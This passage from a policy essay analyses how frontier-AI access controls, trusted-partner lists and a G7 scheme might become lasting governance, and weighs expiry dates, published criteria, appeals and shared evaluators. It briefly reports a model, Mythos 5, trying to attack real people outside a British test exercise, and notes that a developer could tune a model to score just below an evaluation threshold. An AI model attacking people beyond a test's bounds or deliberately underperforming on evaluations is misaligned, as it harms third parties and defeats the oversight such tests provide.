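After Trump signed his executive order, the American law firm Ropes & Gray warned that companies might find the voluntary framework hard to refuse. When many large companies join a voluntary scheme, its terms tend to become the standard of care for everyone, and a company that stays out faces informal pressure. The lawyers also expected the choice of trusted partners to create tiers, with some companies getting the best models early.

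Events have mostly followed this pattern. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, observed that within weeks the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. Reddy is right about the influence, but Commerce used its export powers, not the voluntary system, against Anthropic. On 29 September six developers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It includes independent audits and internal controls, and the US government will continue to rely on self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). By December the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the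 month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

Each of these steps leaves something in place, such as staff, contracts or deadlines. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order as scaffolding for a mandatory regime, because it will give the government a test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A Congress that wanted licences could adopt this test instead of inventing one. This is Pierson's point about set-up costs, and it seems the most convincing argument that early arrangements become lasting governance.

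Those who benefit from lists of trusted partners also want to keep them. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture. The largest companies saw the framework, but there is no public evidence that they drafted it.

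Insiders can also have an advantage without the arrangement reinforcing itself. A place on the access list is worth more when competitors lack one, just as fair trade labels were worth more to the first coffee cooperatives to have them. Members therefore have a reason to keep the list short. That protects their places, but it doesn't draw in the rest of the world as a growing network would.

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, expects today's design to last for generations, because "architecture long outlives intentions". She argues that people who depend on a few companies' systems can neither leave nor have a say, and that Washington's secret framework adds no right of appeal. She supports this with the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review content decisions and eventually gave more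 than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board. This is good evidence that a company keeps control of an overseer it creates, but weaker evidence that institutions become lasting, since Facebook easily bypassed an elaborate and expensive one.

### The case that they won't

Mok answers fears that a few American companies will rule AI by saying, "In AI, we have China." In June, while the G7 leaders discussed access to American models, China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). Downloadable Chinese models give governments a substitute that nobody can switch off, which they never had for the internet's root. By exempting lower-cost open models from the framework, American officials have also accepted that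 part of the market will stay outside its controls.

Substitutes are still weakest for the restricted cyber models, where access controls matter most. Konwinski wants a research commons that would pool public, philanthropic and company money so that scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private lab. He concedes that it wouldn't match the largest labs' budgets. The commons could make researchers less dependent on a few companies, but it would not give a power company in Ghana the strongest tool for finding flaws in its software.

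Access restrictions can outlast the models they cover, because a company can apply them to its next model and keep the same approved users. Railway gauges outlasted individual trains for a similar reason. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September, and a restriction on any one of them loses its purpose once ordinary models catch up. This fast turnover makes each restriction short-lived, but it may strengthen the list of people who get the next model first.

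The authoriser has already changed once, less than ten weeks after Glasswing opened. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried took the quick reversal of the controls as a sign that the situation was volatile. She left open whether Anthropic's agreement with the government would become a template for other companies. The largest developers have since accepted the August framework and signed the September commitment, so something like a template seems to be spreading. Early changes are also weak evidence about later ones. Control of the root, for example, looked unsettled in 1997 but was hard to move two years later.

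Lawyers writing for Just Security, an online law journal, expected courts to stop any mandatory permit immediately because Congress had not authorized one. The argument is plausible, but it did little to constrain officials in June. Commerce withdrew its controls a week after a customer sued, so the dispute over its powers remained unresolved. Courts can stop a permanent licensing system more easily than a series of short interventions, and a company that wants approval for its next model has little reason to sue.

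The best evidence against early arrangements becoming lasting governance is that the previous American scheme did not last. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, published in September 2024, Belfield (2024) wrote that new reporting and testing requirements would create their own pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. Four months later Trump revoked the Biden order on which the American requirements rested, even though companies had begun to adapt to it. Another president could revoke Trump's own order, unless companies or Congress come to depend on it first.

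### Three arrangements, taken separately

The company programmes meet the test of choice, because Anthropic and OpenAI set up different access controls for the same problem. The evidence that these arrangements reinforce themselves is weaker. Both companies have paid for vetting systems, and their users have arranged work around the models, but nobody has shown that organisations apply because others have. Anthropic first restricted access to give defenders a head start, a reason that should expire by mid-2027 if its forecast is right. Its later worry about weak safeguards may then keep the restrictions in place, much as a new reason preserved Social Security's rules. Public models with filters, such as Fable 5, are a feasible alternative, and there is no sign yet that switching to them has become more expensive.

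The US partner list also had rivals, including the companies' own access controls and the statutory process that Anthropic requested. Of the three, it has the strongest mechanism for lasting, since many companies already want a place on it. The reason for the list still holds, as far as outsiders can tell. A public law could feasibly replace it, and Congress is considering early bills on frontier AI, according to the Center for American Progress. Each new commitment between companies and the White House may make the list harder to replace, but outsiders can't measure how much because the framework is secret. The list is at most path-dependent, and it is only a few months old.

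The G7 scheme has no operator, members or rules. The G7 itself has no formal powers (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026) and mainly lets governments coordinate policy. The choice is therefore still wide open, and the other three tests cannot be applied.

The features that separated open from closed gates on the internet come out like this:

| Feature | Company programmes | US partner list | G7 scheme |
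|---|---|---|---|
| Exit or rival | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Gatekeeper needs latecomers | Partly, as customers and testers | Partly, for chips | Partly, for chips |
| Divides by territory | No | No | Possibly, if countries become partners |
| Fixed date for outsiders | No | No | No |
| Published entry criteria | Partly | No | No |
| Someone can hand over power | Yes, if Washington allows it | Yes | Nobody holds any yet |
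| Outside shock | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it passed within weeks |

On the internet, latecomers gained votes where the gatekeeper needed them and some event forced a decision. Today's AI gatekeepers need some countries more than others, and no event has yet forced a decision. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporters control. The few countries that host those companies could press for a say, but Kenya hosts none of them.

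The G7 scheme is the only one that could be divided by territory, with each partner country controlling admission at home much as Kenya controls who manages the domain .ke. But a model in the wrong hands can harm people anywhere, whereas a badly run .ke mostly harms Kenyans, so other partners would want a right to object.

### Dates, criteria and appeals

The design options below all copy something that worked at another gate. They also all cost some security, though not equally.

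Expiry dates would force a decision that AI gatekeepers can now postpone. Stanger proposes community-run AI systems that retire after three years unless their boards renew them. Access restrictions on a frontier model can't simply lapse, because the model may still be dangerous and an attacker could wait for the date. It would be safer to keep the restriction and let only the rules on who gets access expire. Intelsat's experience suggests that the expiry date should trigger a conference that includes the latecomers. The terms that apply if talks fail also matter, since Intelsat's open-ended interim terms favoured Comsat. The operator would have a reason to negotiate if it lost its sole right to choose partners when talks failed.

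Publishing criteria would be easier. The 28 groups asked for the framework's standards, requirements and structure, and conceded that officials might need to withhold some parts. A developer who knew the exact test tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker who knew every check on applicants could build a front company to pass them. Officials could deal with the first problem by publishing what the tests cover and keeping the tasks secret. OpenAI already publishes much of what it requires from Daybreak applicants and still decides each case. That discretion is also the weakness of relying on published criteria alone, as CNNIC found with Google.

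A right of appeal would let applicants contest a refusal. Conner wants disclosure and court review, and suggests an override by Congress, but these would help American companies first. A foreign ministry might struggle to bring a case in an American court, so latecomers would need a panel that accepts them as parties. Bekele's record of reviews suggests that the panel must be able to order admission, keep its costs low, and examine how staff behaved. But a panel with that power will sometimes admit an organisation that later leaks, and officials may have to reveal intelligence to defend a refusal. When browser makers need to act quickly, they remove a certificate issuer first and argue afterwards. An AI panel could do the same, but applicants refused by mistake would be shut out in the meantime.

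### Evaluators and a shared body

Foreign evaluators would give governments their own evidence about whether a restriction is justified. Belfield proposes an international agency that would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. His plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power, so that only a few visible companies will need monitoring.

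Each evaluator needs access to a model with few safeguards, which adds another place it could leak from. Testing can also be dangerous, as when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a British exercise. But that incident was worth knowing about, and a company testing alone might not have told anyone. Evaluators can lose their access, as the British institute almost did, and no one has to act on their findings. A rule like ICANN's for governments' consensus advice would at least require the gatekeeper to respond to them.

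A shared vetting body would go furthest. In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Wall Street firms fund to regulate themselves. Companies would submit models for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, and models would eventually have to pass before release in the United States. Stanger thinks this would be far better than case-by-case intervention, but expects the industry to control its own overseer. A more basic problem for latecomers is that they want a say over who can use the models, while the body would judge the models themselves.

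A body that judged users could require approval from both the applicant's home government and a joint committee. If each admitted one dangerous applicant in a hundred and rejected one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes were independent, together they would admit one dangerous applicant in ten thousand but reject 19 per cent of the good ones. Sharing the decision can therefore improve security, provided that the vetters don't make the same mistakes, but it makes access harder for good applicants. The members would also have to share intelligence about applicants, which the United States might agree to do with Britain but not with most other countries. If any member could veto an applicant, political disputes would keep out organisations that posed no danger.

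### Voice and access are different goods

A latecomer might reasonably object that it needs access to the model more than a say in who gets it. Kenya gets fast answers from root servers it doesn't run, and most of its internet users have no reason to care who does. Similarly, a health ministry may benefit more from good defensive tools in ten hospitals than from a seat on a committee that meets twice a year. Giving governments a say could even reduce access, since a committee of cautious governments might admit fewer organisations than Anthropic would alone. Among the design options, published criteria and appeals mainly help latecomers get access, while expiry dates and a shared body mainly help them get a say. Evaluators give a government information it can use for either purpose.

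The June cut-off showed the weakness of having access without a say in decisions about it. Fried reports that the French government's advisory council on AI called it "the materialization of the kill switch". She expects access to frontier models to become a geopolitical privilege, and advises governments to treat a model as critical infrastructure and plan for losing it at short notice, for example by making sure they can move their work to another supplier.

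A guarantee of notice might serve many latecomers better than a vote. The gatekeeper would promise not to withdraw access from an approved hospital or public agency without warning, unless it suspected that user of misuse. This also carries a security risk, because if the model itself proved dangerous, everyone with a guarantee could keep using it until the notice ran out. Washington would probably want an exception for emergencies, and would presumably have invoked it in June. Still, three weeks' notice would have preserved British hospitals' access for the whole episode, since the controls lasted 18 days.
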